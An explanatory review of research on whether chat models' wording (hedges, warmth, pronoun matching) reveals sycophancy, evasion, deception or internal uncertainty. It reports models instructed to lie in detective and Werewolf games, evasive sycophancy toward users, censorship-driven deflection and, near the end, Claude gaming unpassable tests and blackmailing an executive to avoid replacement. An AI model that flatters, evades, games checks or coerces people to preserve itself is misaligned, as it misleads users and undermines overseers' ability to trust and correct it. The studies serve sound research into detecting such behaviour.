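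Models were much more lenient with the user. When they had judged a narrator to be in the wrong, they did not judge the user the same way in 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of cases. The reverse was much rarer. Li and colleagues treat the difference as *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

However, the two versions differed in more than whose behaviour was at issue, because only the one about a stranger came with an added request for an evaluation. A model given only an opinion might reasonably have treated it as the start of a conversation. *SWAY* (2026), another study of users' wording, cites experiments in which sycophancy was substantially higher after statements than after questions, and higher still when the user wrote in the first person.

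Li and colleagues then kept the post the same and added a description of the user's recent mood to the model's hidden instructions, which is a cleaner comparison because little else changed. When the user was described as lonely, models were on average 12.9 percentage points more likely to withhold the judgment that the user was in the wrong. The increase was 10.3 points for a distressed user and 7.8 for a joyful one. Since even joy had an effect, part of the change may come from mentioning feelings at all, which could prompt the model to give emotional support.

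For the unpopular opinions, a negative mood mostly made models avoid taking sides, and they seldom switched from disagreement to agreement. Li and colleagues call this avoidance *evasive sycophancy*. Some replies discussed only the least controversial part of a post, and others restated the user's view and called the matter complex. DeepSeek often turned to the user's presumed feelings, while GPT-5 sometimes redirected the conversation with an open-ended question.

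### Warm replies that take no side

Li and colleagues also measured the wording of the models' replies to the opinion posts. Programs counted hedges and boosters per sentence, and a trained classifier estimated how likely each reply was to contain a strong emotional reaction, such as sympathy. GPT-4.1 separately labeled each reply as agreeing, partly agreeing, disagreeing or taking no side, and its labels matched those of human annotators well.

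| Position of the reply | Boosters | Emotional warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | High | Lowest |
| Disagrees | Low | Fairly high |
| Takes no side | High | Highest |

Replies that disagreed also had more hedges like "perhaps", and fewer words like "definitely", than replies that agreed. The hedges softened the disagreement, but they don't show that a model was avoiding the question, since these replies did express disagreement.

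Replies that took no side were the warmest on average, and they also had many boosters. This seems odd if boosters express commitment to a claim, but they can strengthen sympathy just as easily. "That sounds absolutely exhausting" contains a booster and takes no position on the user's opinion. (The paper's closing summary wrongly groups these replies with the ones that had few boosters.)

In this experiment, the warmest type of reply also revealed the least about the model's assessment of the user's opinion. Someone who used warmth as a sign of openness would therefore have given the most evasive replies the highest scores. It is natural to assume that warm replies are open, because people often confide in those they feel close to, and a cold reply can seem guarded.

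Part of this result follows from the definitions. The judge's instructions gave replies that "only validate emotions" as an example of taking no side, so that category was bound to include many sympathetic ones. The size of the difference in warmth is therefore not very informative, but such replies still show that warmth and openness do not always occur together.

Mentioning the user's mood also tended to increase both hedges and boosters. Li and colleagues tested seven moods in each of seven models. Hedges became significantly more frequent in 35 of the 49 comparisons and boosters in 42. A single confidence score calculated by subtracting one from the other might show no change, even though the models were writing quite differently.

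### Softer wording with the same verdict

Other evidence comes from changing a reply's manner while keeping its verdict. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite human comments that told Reddit users they were in the wrong. The model made the comments more receptive, for instance by acknowledging the other person's view and hedging. The rewritten comments kept their verdict in 97.9% of cases but scored higher on common measures of *social sycophancy*, which are based on signs such as validation, positive wording and indirectness.

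In a further experiment, 200 people compared original replies with receptive versions that reached the same conclusion. They rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. The preference was just as strong among people who thought the original poster was in the wrong, so the raters weren't simply siding with the poster. Model-written replies were already fairly receptive, and their receptive versions scored only 0.13 points higher.

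Isley and colleagues also tested whether models are easier on the user than on a stranger. They presented each case once from the user's point of view and once in a neutral third-person form, and compared the verdicts:

$$\text{deference} = P(\text{harsher on the stranger}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{same verdict})$$

A score of 0.5 means the third-person version made the verdict harsher as often as milder. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Llama 4 Scout, an older open model, scored 0.56, so harsher verdicts on the stranger were 12 percentage points more common than milder ones.

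These models were therefore not generally more lenient with the user, unlike the ones Li and colleagues tested. Newer models may be less sycophantic, but the experiments also used different prompts and scoring methods, so it's hard to tell how much models have improved. A model can also score 0.5 even if its verdicts changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

An instruction about a model's manner can also change its verdict, although the two are separable. When Isley and colleagues told Claude to be more receptive, its deference score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, and Gemini's rose from 0.49 to 0.54. The scores barely changed when the models first wrote a reply and then revised its wording without changing the verdict. If a companion app's developer asks for a gentler tone and an investigator then notices more hedges, the investigator should also check the advice, because they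 can't tell from the hedges whether it has changed.

### An interviewer who plays the therapist

Users can also affect how a model talks about itself. Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, interviewed versions of ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini about their "earliest days", their failures and their fears. They ended each interview with the GAD-7, a questionnaire that screens people for anxiety. Scores range from 0 to 21, and a score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate anxiety in a person.

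There were four styles of interview, with 25 sessions each.

| Interview style | Mean GAD-7 score | Sessions scoring 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Warm therapist | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapist, who asks the model to restate its answers in a more balanced way | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral interviewer | 0.04 | 0% |
| Interviewer who invites the model to say if it has no feelings | 0.00 | 0% |

An average of 0.04 means that the 25 neutral interviews scored one point in total. The models recognised the questionnaire in every session, so recognition can't explain the difference. There is also little reason to think that the warm interviews uncovered anxiety the neutral ones had missed, because the questionnaire asks about the last two weeks and each session was a new conversation with the product's memory turned off.

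The warm and neutral prompts differed in more than warmth, so warmth alone may not explain why the models described themselves as anxious. The warm prompt made the model a therapy client and asked for 8 to 12 sentences per answer. The neutral prompt made it a respondent in a structured interview, asked for 6 to 10 sentences, and discouraged reassuring language and extra storytelling. Any of these changes could have lowered the score.

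Another of the group's experiments varied warmth and role separately. It counted themes such as shame, constraint and fear of replacement in the models' answers, rather than using the GAD-7. Casting the model as a client increased these themes. Warmth reduced them sharply in Gemini but only slightly overall, and the overall reduction could be due to chance. The anxiety scores are therefore more likely due to the client role than to the interviewer's warmth. Models don't always accept that role, and Claude repeatedly declined it when Khadangi and colleagues offered it.

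Much of what the models said about themselves was similar in the warm and neutral interviews. They talked about their training and limits in both, but used far more emotional language to describe these in the warm interviews. The setting affected how the models presented themselves, just as changing the chat template can change a model's disclaimers without any change to the network.

Banning particular words had a more superficial effect. When Khadangi and colleagues told models not to mention training, developers or related ideas, explicit references to training fell from 17.1% of answers to 1.1%. But paraphrased references appeared in 29.1% of answers with the ban and 22.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who searched only for the banned terms would have wrongly concluded that the models had almost stopped talking about the subject.

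### Copying the user's style

Some apparent rapport may come from a model copying the user. People often adjust their style to the person they're talking to, partly for social reasons. Linguists call this *accommodation*. If a friendly user writes with many pronouns and the model does the same, a reader may conclude that the two are getting on well.

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 open models continue conversations from everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews. Each model took over one speaker's part from the sixth turn. The researchers compared its replies with what the original speaker had said, and with random lines from other conversations. For each type of function word, they measured how closely the rate in a reply (*a*) matched the rate in the previous turn (*b*):

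$$\text{style match} = 1 - \frac{|a - b|}{a + b}$$

If personal pronouns make up 10% of the user's words and 6% of the reply's, the match is 1 − 4/16, or 0.75. Identical rates give a match of 1.

The models' replies matched the previous turn better than random lines did in 44 of 48 combinations of model and dataset, averaged over all types of function word. For personal pronouns, the improvement was statistically significant in 87.5% of combinations. Models sometimes matched the other speaker more closely than the original human had, although post-trained models did so less than base models. Blevins and colleagues suggest that the copying comes from pretraining, which teaches a network to continue a document in the same style. Such a network would match a user's pronouns whether or not it had anything like a wish to be close to the user.

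The models in that study were continuing other people's conversations. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, looked at real conversations with ChatGPT in eight languages, from the period when it ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For each type of word, the measure was how much more likely a reply was to contain it if the message before it did:

$$\text{convergence} = P(\text{word in reply} \mid \text{word in message}) - P(\text{word in reply})$$

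Suppose a model uses a negation such as "not" in 60% of all its replies, but in 80% of its replies to messages that contain one. Its convergence on negations is then 0.2. The table gives Blevins's results for English.

| Type of word | ChatGPT matching users | Users matching ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| All function words, average | 0.068 | 0.035 |
| Personal pronouns | 0.086 | 0.048 |
| Negations | 0.213 | 0.081 |

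ChatGPT matched its users about twice as much as they matched it, and the same imbalance appeared in all eight languages. The users matched ChatGPT about as much as people match each other in everyday dialogues. Convergence did not consistently rise during a conversation, though one might expect it to if it reflected growing rapport.

Some of this convergence may come from a shared topic rather than copying. A request for computer code and the code that answers it both contain few pronouns, while a message about a friend and the reply to it both contain many. Blevins's measure would count this as convergence even if the user's style had no effect on the model. The same weakness applies to the finding that GPT-4-Turbo matched the function words of forum posts more closely than people did. Either cause, though, makes rapport about equally hard to judge.

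An experiment could separate copying from the effect of topic by keeping the request the same and changing only its style. One user might write, "I'm not sure I can face calling her. What do you think I should do?" Another might write, "Advice needed: whether to call estranged friend." If the first gets a reply full of "I" and "you" and the second gets an impersonal one, the model has probably matched each user's style. If both replies recommend calling and offer to help plan it, the impersonal wording doesn't suggest that the model is less engaged. If the second user gets less help, the replies differ in more than pronouns, and the pronouns alone wouldn't have shown that.

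## Experiments with models told to deceive

Readers of most transcripts can't be sure whether a vague reply is evasive, because they don't know what an open reply would have contained. Researchers can remove that doubt by giving a model something to hide and permission to deceive, then counting the markers in its replies. This is the most direct test of whether the markers are signs of evasion, but a model set up this way may write differently from one that evades a question without being asked to.

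### A detective game with one liar

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) invited visitors at an Italian science festival to play detective. GPT-4.1 played two suspects, only one of them guilty. In one scenario, the suspects were chatbots that might have sent an insulting email from the festival's account. The visitor could ask each suspect up to four questions in Italian, then had to choose which one to "shut off". Neither suspect had access to the other's conversation.

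Both suspects had hidden instructions to persuade the detective to keep them on. The innocent one had to tell the truth and explain anything it left out. The guilty one could lie but didn't have to, so it could save its lies for when they would help.

Visitors completed 415 games in three days and identified the guilty suspect in 56.6% of them, slightly better than guessing. Players who used all eight questions did no better (56.4%). In most games, players asked both suspects much the same questions, but this didn't detectably help. Players who accused a suspect outright were right less often than those who didn't (50.6% vs. 60.2%), though the difference could be due to chance.

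The suspects' wording did differ. The table gives averages over 2,269 replies.

| Marker | Innocent suspect | Guilty suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Replies with at least one hedge | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Hedges per reply | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Question marks per reply | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Ellipses ("...") per reply | 0.004 | 0.024 |

The difference in ellipses could be due to chance. The hedges came from a list of 19 Italian expressions, including "forse" ("perhaps"), "penso" ("I think") and "non ricordo" ("I don't remember"). Each suspect gave nearly three replies per game, so the guilty one asked the player a question back about once per game, and the innocent one about once every three games. Candussio and colleagues did not count pronouns.

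### A classifier that beat the players

Candussio and colleagues then trained a simple classifier, a logistic regression, to pick the guilty suspect from each suspect's average word count, hedges, question marks and ellipses, and from the differences between the two suspects on these measures. They trained it on four-fifths of the games and tested it on the rest, rotating until every game had been used for testing. It was right 75.6% of the time.

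The difference in question marks had the largest coefficient (1.33), followed by hedges (0.96), ellipses (0.78) and word count (−0.61, negative because the guilty suspect wrote less). Even simply picking the suspect who used fewer words was right in 60.8% of games, more often than the players were.

The comparison is a little unfair to the players, because the classifier had learned from about 330 solved games and they had only the rules. The classifier could also have learned that liars hedge less if that had been the pattern, so its success doesn't mean that anyone could have predicted in advance whether liars would hedge more or less.

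The task was also easier than judging an ordinary chat. The classifier had to pick the one guilty suspect from a pair, so it could compare the two, whereas a user with a single chat has no innocent counterpart to compare it with. If the overall scores of guilty and innocent suspects follow bell curves of equal width, 75.6% accuracy at choosing between a pair corresponds to about 69% at judging one suspect alone, when half are guilty. The real figure would probably be lower, because comparing two suspects who answered similar questions helps to cancel out the effect of the questions.

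Candussio and colleagues acknowledge that they treated replies from the same game as independent, which exaggerates the statistical certainty. This is probably a minor problem for hedges, because even if all of a suspect's replies in a game counted as one observation, the gap between 16.6% and 29.8% would still be about 4.5 standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce. It matters more that they used only one model and three scenarios, and did not test the classifier on a scenario left out of its training data.

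### Lying, diverting or acting the part

The table compares replies from two roles, so any reply from the guilty suspect counts as deceptive, even if every word was true. As in the human accounts that Loconte and Kleinberg studied, this mixture of lies and true statements could make the markers of actual lying look weaker than they are.

The instructions may have directly produced the strongest marker, question marks. In every scenario, they told the guilty suspect to "divert" if the detective asked a particular question, such as how it had sent the email. Answering with another question is an obvious way to do that. One scenario's instructions told the suspect to divert the conversation "without directly lying". The question marks may therefore indicate evasion more than lying. Even so, they are weak evidence of how GPT-4.1 would evade a question without being told to.

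The instructions didn't mention hedging, so one possible explanation for the hedges is a shortage of facts. In the email case, the innocent suspect had spent the evening on routine system checks, which gave it an alibi, while the guilty suspect had to invent one. Models also hedge more when they get things wrong with no reason to deceive. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of factual errors, models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, a gap about as large as the one between the two suspects.

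GPT-4.1 may also have been imitating how liars are supposed to talk. Suspects in detective stories often hesitate and answer one question with another, and a model asked to play a guilty suspect could easily copy them. Models do seem to have learned this stereotype. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) examined the reasons that language models gave when judging whether people were lying, and found that they relied on cues such as vagueness, hesitation and indirect answers. If GPT-4.1 was performing these cues, the markers show what it associates with liars, and they could disappear when a model has something to hide but isn't playing a guilty character.

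Small changes to the game would help separate these explanations. An innocent suspect with no alibi would show how much a lack of facts contributes. A guilty suspect with a detailed cover story and no instruction to divert would show whether hedges and questions still appear without either cause. To measure the stereotype, the researchers could ask GPT-4.1 to write a scene in which a guilty chatbot is questioned, then compare that character's markers with those of the guilty suspect.

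### The opposite direction from people

Hauch found that people use slightly fewer tentative words in lies than in true accounts, but GPT-4.1 used more when deceiving. Being asked to deceive is unlikely to explain this difference alone, because the DEFABEL participants also argued against their beliefs at a researcher's request, and Velutharambath and colleagues found no significant link between the participants' hedges and deception.

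A better explanation may be that "truthful" meant something different in the game. Truthful people may have gaps in their memory to admit, but the innocent suspect had a short, complete list of facts and an instruction to be transparent, so it had little to be unsure about. The reversal could come as much from the innocent suspect's unusual certainty as from anything the guilty one did. Researchers testing these markers in chat models therefore can't rely on studies of people to predict whether deception will make a marker more or less common.

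### Twelve models playing Werewolf

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, studied more models in another game, Werewolf. A few players are secretly wolves who know each other's identities, and the others try to vote them out. The study analysed 150 games in Chinese among 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. It compared ordinary wolves only with ordinary villagers, who have no special powers, to avoid comparing players with different jobs.

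They also had six models write speeches for the same 200 moments in these games. The conversation up to that point was identical each time, and only a sentence about the model's identity and aim changed. The table shows how many more dictionary matches per 100 words wolves had than villagers.

| Marker | Wolves in real games | Wolf told to speak like a villager | Wolf told to avoid suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
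| Hedging | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.07 |
| Uncertainty | +0.07 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Certainty | +0.07 | +0.16 | +0.18 |
| Self-reference | +0.04 | +0.07 | +0.06 |
| References to others | +0.15 | +0.09 | +0.10 |

Wolves hedged more, as the guilty suspect did, but they also used more words of certainty. They referred to themselves more often too, contrary to the idea that liars avoid "I". These differences are all tiny. Without adjusting for model or speech length, a random wolf's speech scores higher on hedging than a random villager's only about 51% of the time, counting ties as half.

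The experiment fits the idea that models play a part. The wolves had no teammates to protect and no particular event to cover up, yet one sentence raised their rate of hedging, even when that sentence told them to sound like villagers. But the wolves did have an identity to hide, and Cui and colleagues changed identity and aim together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of acting from that of concealment.

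Three people scored 392 speeches without knowing who had made them. They found that wolves over-explained their innocence more than villagers did, a difference that the word counts did not measure. In the detective game, by contrast, the guilty suspect was briefer, so the signs depend on the game even among models told to deceive.

### Rewriting truths as lies

If models have a stereotype of lying, it should appear when someone asks them to make a true story sound false. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, gave this task to people and Llama 3.3. They used short personal stories, some true and some that other people had invented from a summary. A classifier trained to tell the two kinds apart was 78% accurate. People and Llama could rewrite a story up to ten times to reverse the classifier's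 label while keeping the story's meaning, and saw the label and the classifier's confidence after each rewrite. After exclusions, there were 223 attempts at the task by people and 278 by Llama.

Pfründer and colleagues also measured how the rewriting changed the wording. Two of their measures come from the theory that liars distance themselves from what they say. *Self-reference* is the share of words such as "I" and "we", and *other-reference* is the share of words such as "you", "she" and "they". The changes below are in percentage points.

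| | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Made an invented story pass as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Made a true story pass as invented | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Change in self-reference | −0.21 | −0.29 |
| Change in other-reference | +0.04 | −1.19 |
| Change in "cognition" words, aiming to sound true | −0.91 | −1.36 |
| Change in "cognition" words, aiming to sound invented | +1.93 | −2.32 |

People succeeded about half the time, whether they were trying to make invented stories pass as true or true stories pass as invented. Llama was very good at the first and almost always failed at the second. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, which Pfründer and colleagues tried as alternatives, were also much better at moving the classifier towards "true" than away from it.

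The distancing measures gave almost no indication of the writer's aim. Self-reference changed little, and people and Llama did not differ reliably. If anything, it fell more when the aim was to sound truthful, the opposite of what the theory predicts, but that could be chance. Llama cut other-reference by more than a percentage point whatever its aim. An investigator might take that drop as a sign of distancing, but it was probably just how Llama rewrites text.

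People added "cognition" words, a broad LIWC category that includes "think" and "maybe", to make a story sound invented, and removed them to make it sound true. Llama removed them in both cases. Pfründer and colleagues call this a "truth default" and suggest that Llama lacks a usable model of how deceptive language sounds, perhaps because developers train models to be honest.

Part of Llama's success came from rewriting alone. When its instructions asked only for a paraphrase and didn't mention deception, 35.4% of invented stories passed as true on the first attempt, compared with 53.8% when they stated the goal. Almost no true stories passed as invented with either set of instructions.

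This result counts somewhat against the acting explanation. A model performing a stereotype of lying would probably add words like "maybe", but Llama removed them. However, Llama was editing someone else's story and had to preserve its meaning, which left less room for performance than playing a suspect does. The invented stories weren't ordinary lies either, because their writers made them up on request. GPT-4.1 could still have been acting in the detective game.

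### Evasion that nobody asked for

A game can give a model a reason to deceive without telling it to, which places it between instructed deception and studies of unprompted evasion, where nothing suggests that the model should play a liar. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to eliminate the crew, with Llama 3.2 as every player. They classified 91.2% of deceptive remarks as *equivocation*, meaning vague or noncommittal language, and only 2.2% as false statements. This suggests that models deceive more often by being vague than by lying. However, the only categories were three kinds of deception and unreadable output, so some honest but vague remarks may have been counted as equivocation.

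Political censorship provides examples of model dishonesty outside games. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) argue that models trained to be dishonest for an experiment may not resemble models that are dishonest in ordinary use. Their example is Qwen3, which often gives false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answers correctly, so it evidently has the knowledge.

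Such models seem to avoid subjects in other ways besides hedging. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), four Chinese models deflected in 23% of their answers to political requests in Chinese and 2% of those in English. Deflecting included sending the user to official channels and giving heavily qualified answers. Because heavy qualification is part of the definition, these figures aren't independent evidence that hedges reveal evasion.

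Other evasive replies may contain no hedges, so a program that searches for words like "perhaps" would miss them. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) examined replies that followed the Chinese government's line. About 75% used euphemisms or substituted other terms, while 15% deflected. Models can also be evasive on subjects that no government censors. Li and colleagues found that models answered a user's complaint about political hypocrisy with "social media often amplifies conflict", a firm statement about something the user hadn't asked about.

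Qwen3's inconsistency allows a better test. An investigator could ask it the same question many times, have people sort the answers into true, false and evasive, and then compare the hedges and the questions to the user in each group. Nothing in the prompt would suggest playing a liar, so if evasive answers still had more hedges than true ones, instructions to deceive could not be the reason. The investigator would also need to ask about uncensored subjects that Qwen3 sometimes gets wrong, to check whether ordinary mistakes come with the same extra hedges.

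## Comparing the words with measurements inside the model

When a person says "perhaps", listeners usually assume the person has some doubt. The word would mean much the same in a chat model's reply if something inside the model functioned as doubt and affected its wording. Researchers can look for such a link most easily with uncertainty, because they can estimate it without assuming the model feels anything.

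### Estimating a model's uncertainty

One way to estimate uncertainty is to ask the same question many times. A chat program picks its words partly at random, so a model with no settled answer will tend to contradict itself. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, collected 20 further answers to each factual question and had a language model check how many contradicted the original. The model's *confidence* is 1 minus that share. The language model also scored the answer's *decisiveness*, the probability that a reader would give the claim when judging only by its wording. The two scores are then compared:

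$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - |\text{decisiveness} - \text{confidence}|$$

Suppose a model recommends calling the estranged friend, and 2 of 20 further replies advise against it, so its confidence is 0.9. If "may find it useful to call" leaves a reader 60% sure of the advice, faithfulness is 0.7, and the reply hedges more than the model's consistency warrants. Real advice would be harder to score than the short factual answers that Yona and colleagues used, because two pieces of advice can differ without contradicting each other.

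This method measures consistency, not accuracy. A model that gives the same wrong date 20 times counts as fully confident.

The other common method uses token probabilities. Before each token, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and a researcher can treat the model as confident when one token has nearly all the probability. This method requires only one reply, but *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) points out that it can fail to capture meaning. For example, "1961" and "August 4, 1961" start with different tokens, so a model that divides its probability between them could look uncertain about the year, even though both answers give the same one.

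### Whether hedges follow the uncertainty

Yona and colleagues tested Gemini and GPT models from 2023 and 2024. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, even on questions where their answers varied a lot. The prompt asked for at most one sentence, which may have discouraged hedging. When the researchers told the models to hedge if they were uncertain, the models did so, but often on answers they gave consistently.

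To compare models, Yona and colleagues averaged faithfulness evenly over all levels of confidence. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5, which they use as the baseline. With the ordinary prompt, models scored between 0.52 and 0.57, and the best score with any prompt was 0.70.

But a score of 0.5 is easy to beat. A model that worded every answer with a decisiveness of 0.5 would score 0.75, because its decisiveness would differ from its confidence by only 0.25 on average. A reader could learn nothing about that model's confidence from its hedges, so it's important to also check whether decisiveness and confidence rise and fall together.

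In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) made that check for 16 models on ten sets of questions. The correlation between a model's average decisiveness and its average confidence was statistically significant for only two. Prompting models to reflect on their confidence improved faithfulness by up to 61%. Newer models still have the problem, and current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 for faithfulness, according to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026).

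These studies score hedges by how people understand them, but a model might use the words differently. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 90% confident and "probably" whenever it was 60% confident, readers would be misled, but an investigator who knew the pattern could still infer its confidence from its hedges. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such a pattern in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They calculated each model's average confidence in the sentences containing each hedge, then tested whether those averages held for other questions.

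The averages worked fairly well for new questions from the same set. For GPT-5, their average error was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. On different sets of questions, the error rose to 0.26. The averages for different hedges were also close together, so one could infer little about a model's confidence from the hedge it chose.

Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from one set of questions to another, but much of this agreement depended on Liu and Cohan's inclusion of sentences with no hedge as a category. Without that category, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In these models, whether a sentence contains a hedge seems more informative than whether the hedge is "perhaps" or "probably". The prompt told the models to use a hedge when uncertain, so even this may not apply to ordinary conversation, where hedges can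 also be a matter of courtesy.

### Training that adds hesitation without doubt

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of this reasoning with three estimates of confidence. The correlations below are for individual steps of reasoning.

| Basis of the estimate | What a researcher needs | Correlation with decisiveness |
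|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probabilities for each token | 0.45 |
| Token probabilities weighted using the network's activations, with doubt carried over from earlier steps | The activations and the probabilities | 0.21 |
| Ten new continuations from the same point | Only the text, if the service allows restarting from that point | 0.16 |

The estimates disagree enough that a researcher's conclusions about the same text could depend on which estimate they choose. The highest correlation may also arise partly because the token-probability estimate includes the probabilities of the hedges themselves.

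Gani and colleagues also compared two models with versions that other researchers had trained further on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the results for a set of graduate-level questions.

| Model | Decisiveness | Confidence, from activations | Confidence, from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on reasoning | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
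| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on reasoning | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

After the training, Llama's wording became much less confident, although both estimates of its confidence rose. Qwen's wording also became far more hesitant than the small drop in one of its estimates would suggest. The models probably learned DeepSeek-R1's self-questioning style along with its way of solving problems. An investigator who compared Llama's hedging before and after the training would have concluded that the training made it less confident.

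Training can also bring a model's wording closer to its uncertainty. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) added hedges to a model's own answers and fine-tuned the model on the result. Its hedges then matched its uncertainty better, while the distribution of its answers stayed the same. How well a hedge indicates doubt can therefore differ between two versions of a model, even if both would give the same answers.

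### Directions for character traits

Researchers have no obvious equivalent of repeated answers for measuring a persona, so they look for it in the network's activations. Chen and colleagues developed *persona vectors* in 2025, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method. A persona vector is the average activation for replies that show a trait, such as impoliteness, minus the average for replies that don't. Maczan's disclaimer direction is also a difference between two averages. An automated procedure can find a persona vector from only a description of the trait.

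Adding or subtracting such a vector while the model writes, as Maczan did, is called *steering*. The vector can also be used to measure the activations. Multiplying each number in the activations by the matching number in the vector and summing the results gives a *projection*, which is high when the activations point in the vector's direction.

Like the disclaimer direction, a persona vector may represent only a way of writing. An impoliteness vector, for example, might represent rude phrasing and have little to do with how well the model treats its user. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which studied impoliteness among other traits, warns that the language model used as a judge may be biased toward certain ways of expressing a trait.

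Measuring actions separately from words would help. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) does this by having steered models play economic games, such as deciding how much money to share. For each reply, it records the decision, the projection onto the persona vector, and a rating of how strongly the text expresses the trait. If steering made a model sound more generous but it shared no more money, the vector would control only how the model talks.

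Some vectors seem to affect more than manner. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found signs that these vectors are partly entangled with refusals, so steering one trait can also change how a model handles harmful requests. Steering made the model safer in most tests, but not when Llama was steered for sycophancy. Each result came from a single run.

Instructions can also outweigh the effect of a vector. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), steering for extraversion changed which statements a model chose to describe itself, but had no observable effect when the prompt described an extroverted character. If a company has given a model a persona in its hidden instructions, a vector measured without them may be a poor guide to how the model will present itself.

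### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates a model's usual persona from the other characters it can play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in their usual persona and in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. The *assistant axis* is the average activation for the usual persona minus the average for the roles.

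Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on another identity. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally named the company that developed it, but the steered version described being born in São Paulo. Steering toward the assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful answers to prompts that cast them as dangerous characters. The axis therefore affects what a model will do as well as how it talks about itself.

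Lu and colleagues also tested whether the axis could predict compliance with harmful requests. They gave Qwen a role and an innocent question, measured its position on the axis during the reply, and then made a harmful request. Qwen complied more often when its first reply was further from the assistant end. Across the models, the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52. But the prompt stated the role, and a reader could guess that a demon is more dangerous than an angel. Those two roles were about equally far from the assistant, so the axis couldn't distinguish them, though the demon gave more harmful answers. To show that the axis adds information beyond the words, a study would need replies that read alike but differ in their position on it.

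The models also moved along the axis in ordinary conversations. They stayed near the assistant end when a simulated user wanted help with code or writing, and drifted away when the user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own nature. Their position depended mostly on the user's latest message. A change of manner partway through a chat about the estranged friend could therefore be a response to the user becoming upset.

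The usual assistant persona differs between models, so markers have no common style to detect. The traits closest to that persona included "calm" and "methodical" for Gemma, and "supportive" and "diplomatic" for Llama. So warm wording might be typical of one model and a sign of drift in another.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

The clearest example of behaviour changing without a matching change in wording comes from Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations for its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns common in unemotional text to make the vectors less likely to pick up something unrelated to emotion.

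The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When researchers changed only the dose in a user's message about taking a painkiller, from safe to life-threatening, the "terrified" vector became more active.

Sofroniew and colleagues then gave Claude programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. Claude could admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that worked only for the test cases. Steering strongly against "desperate" reduced cheating to about 5%, while steering strongly towards it raised the rate to about 70%. Steering against "calm" also led to a high rate, about 65%.

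Steering Claude towards "desperate" and steering it away from "calm" could affect its writing very differently. On one task, Claude cheated 30% of the time without steering and every time with a moderate amount of either kind. In the example steered away from "calm", it wrote in capitals, interrupted itself and asked whether it was supposed to cheat. In the example steered towards "desperate", its reasoning looked composed and showed no clear sign of emotion, so a reader looking for agitation would not have noticed the steering.

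Those are single transcripts, and nobody counted pronouns or hedges in them. The "desperate" vector did obviously affect Claude's output in another experiment, where Claude played a company's assistant that was about to be replaced and had discovered an executive's affair. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, and Claude's private reasoning became frantic.

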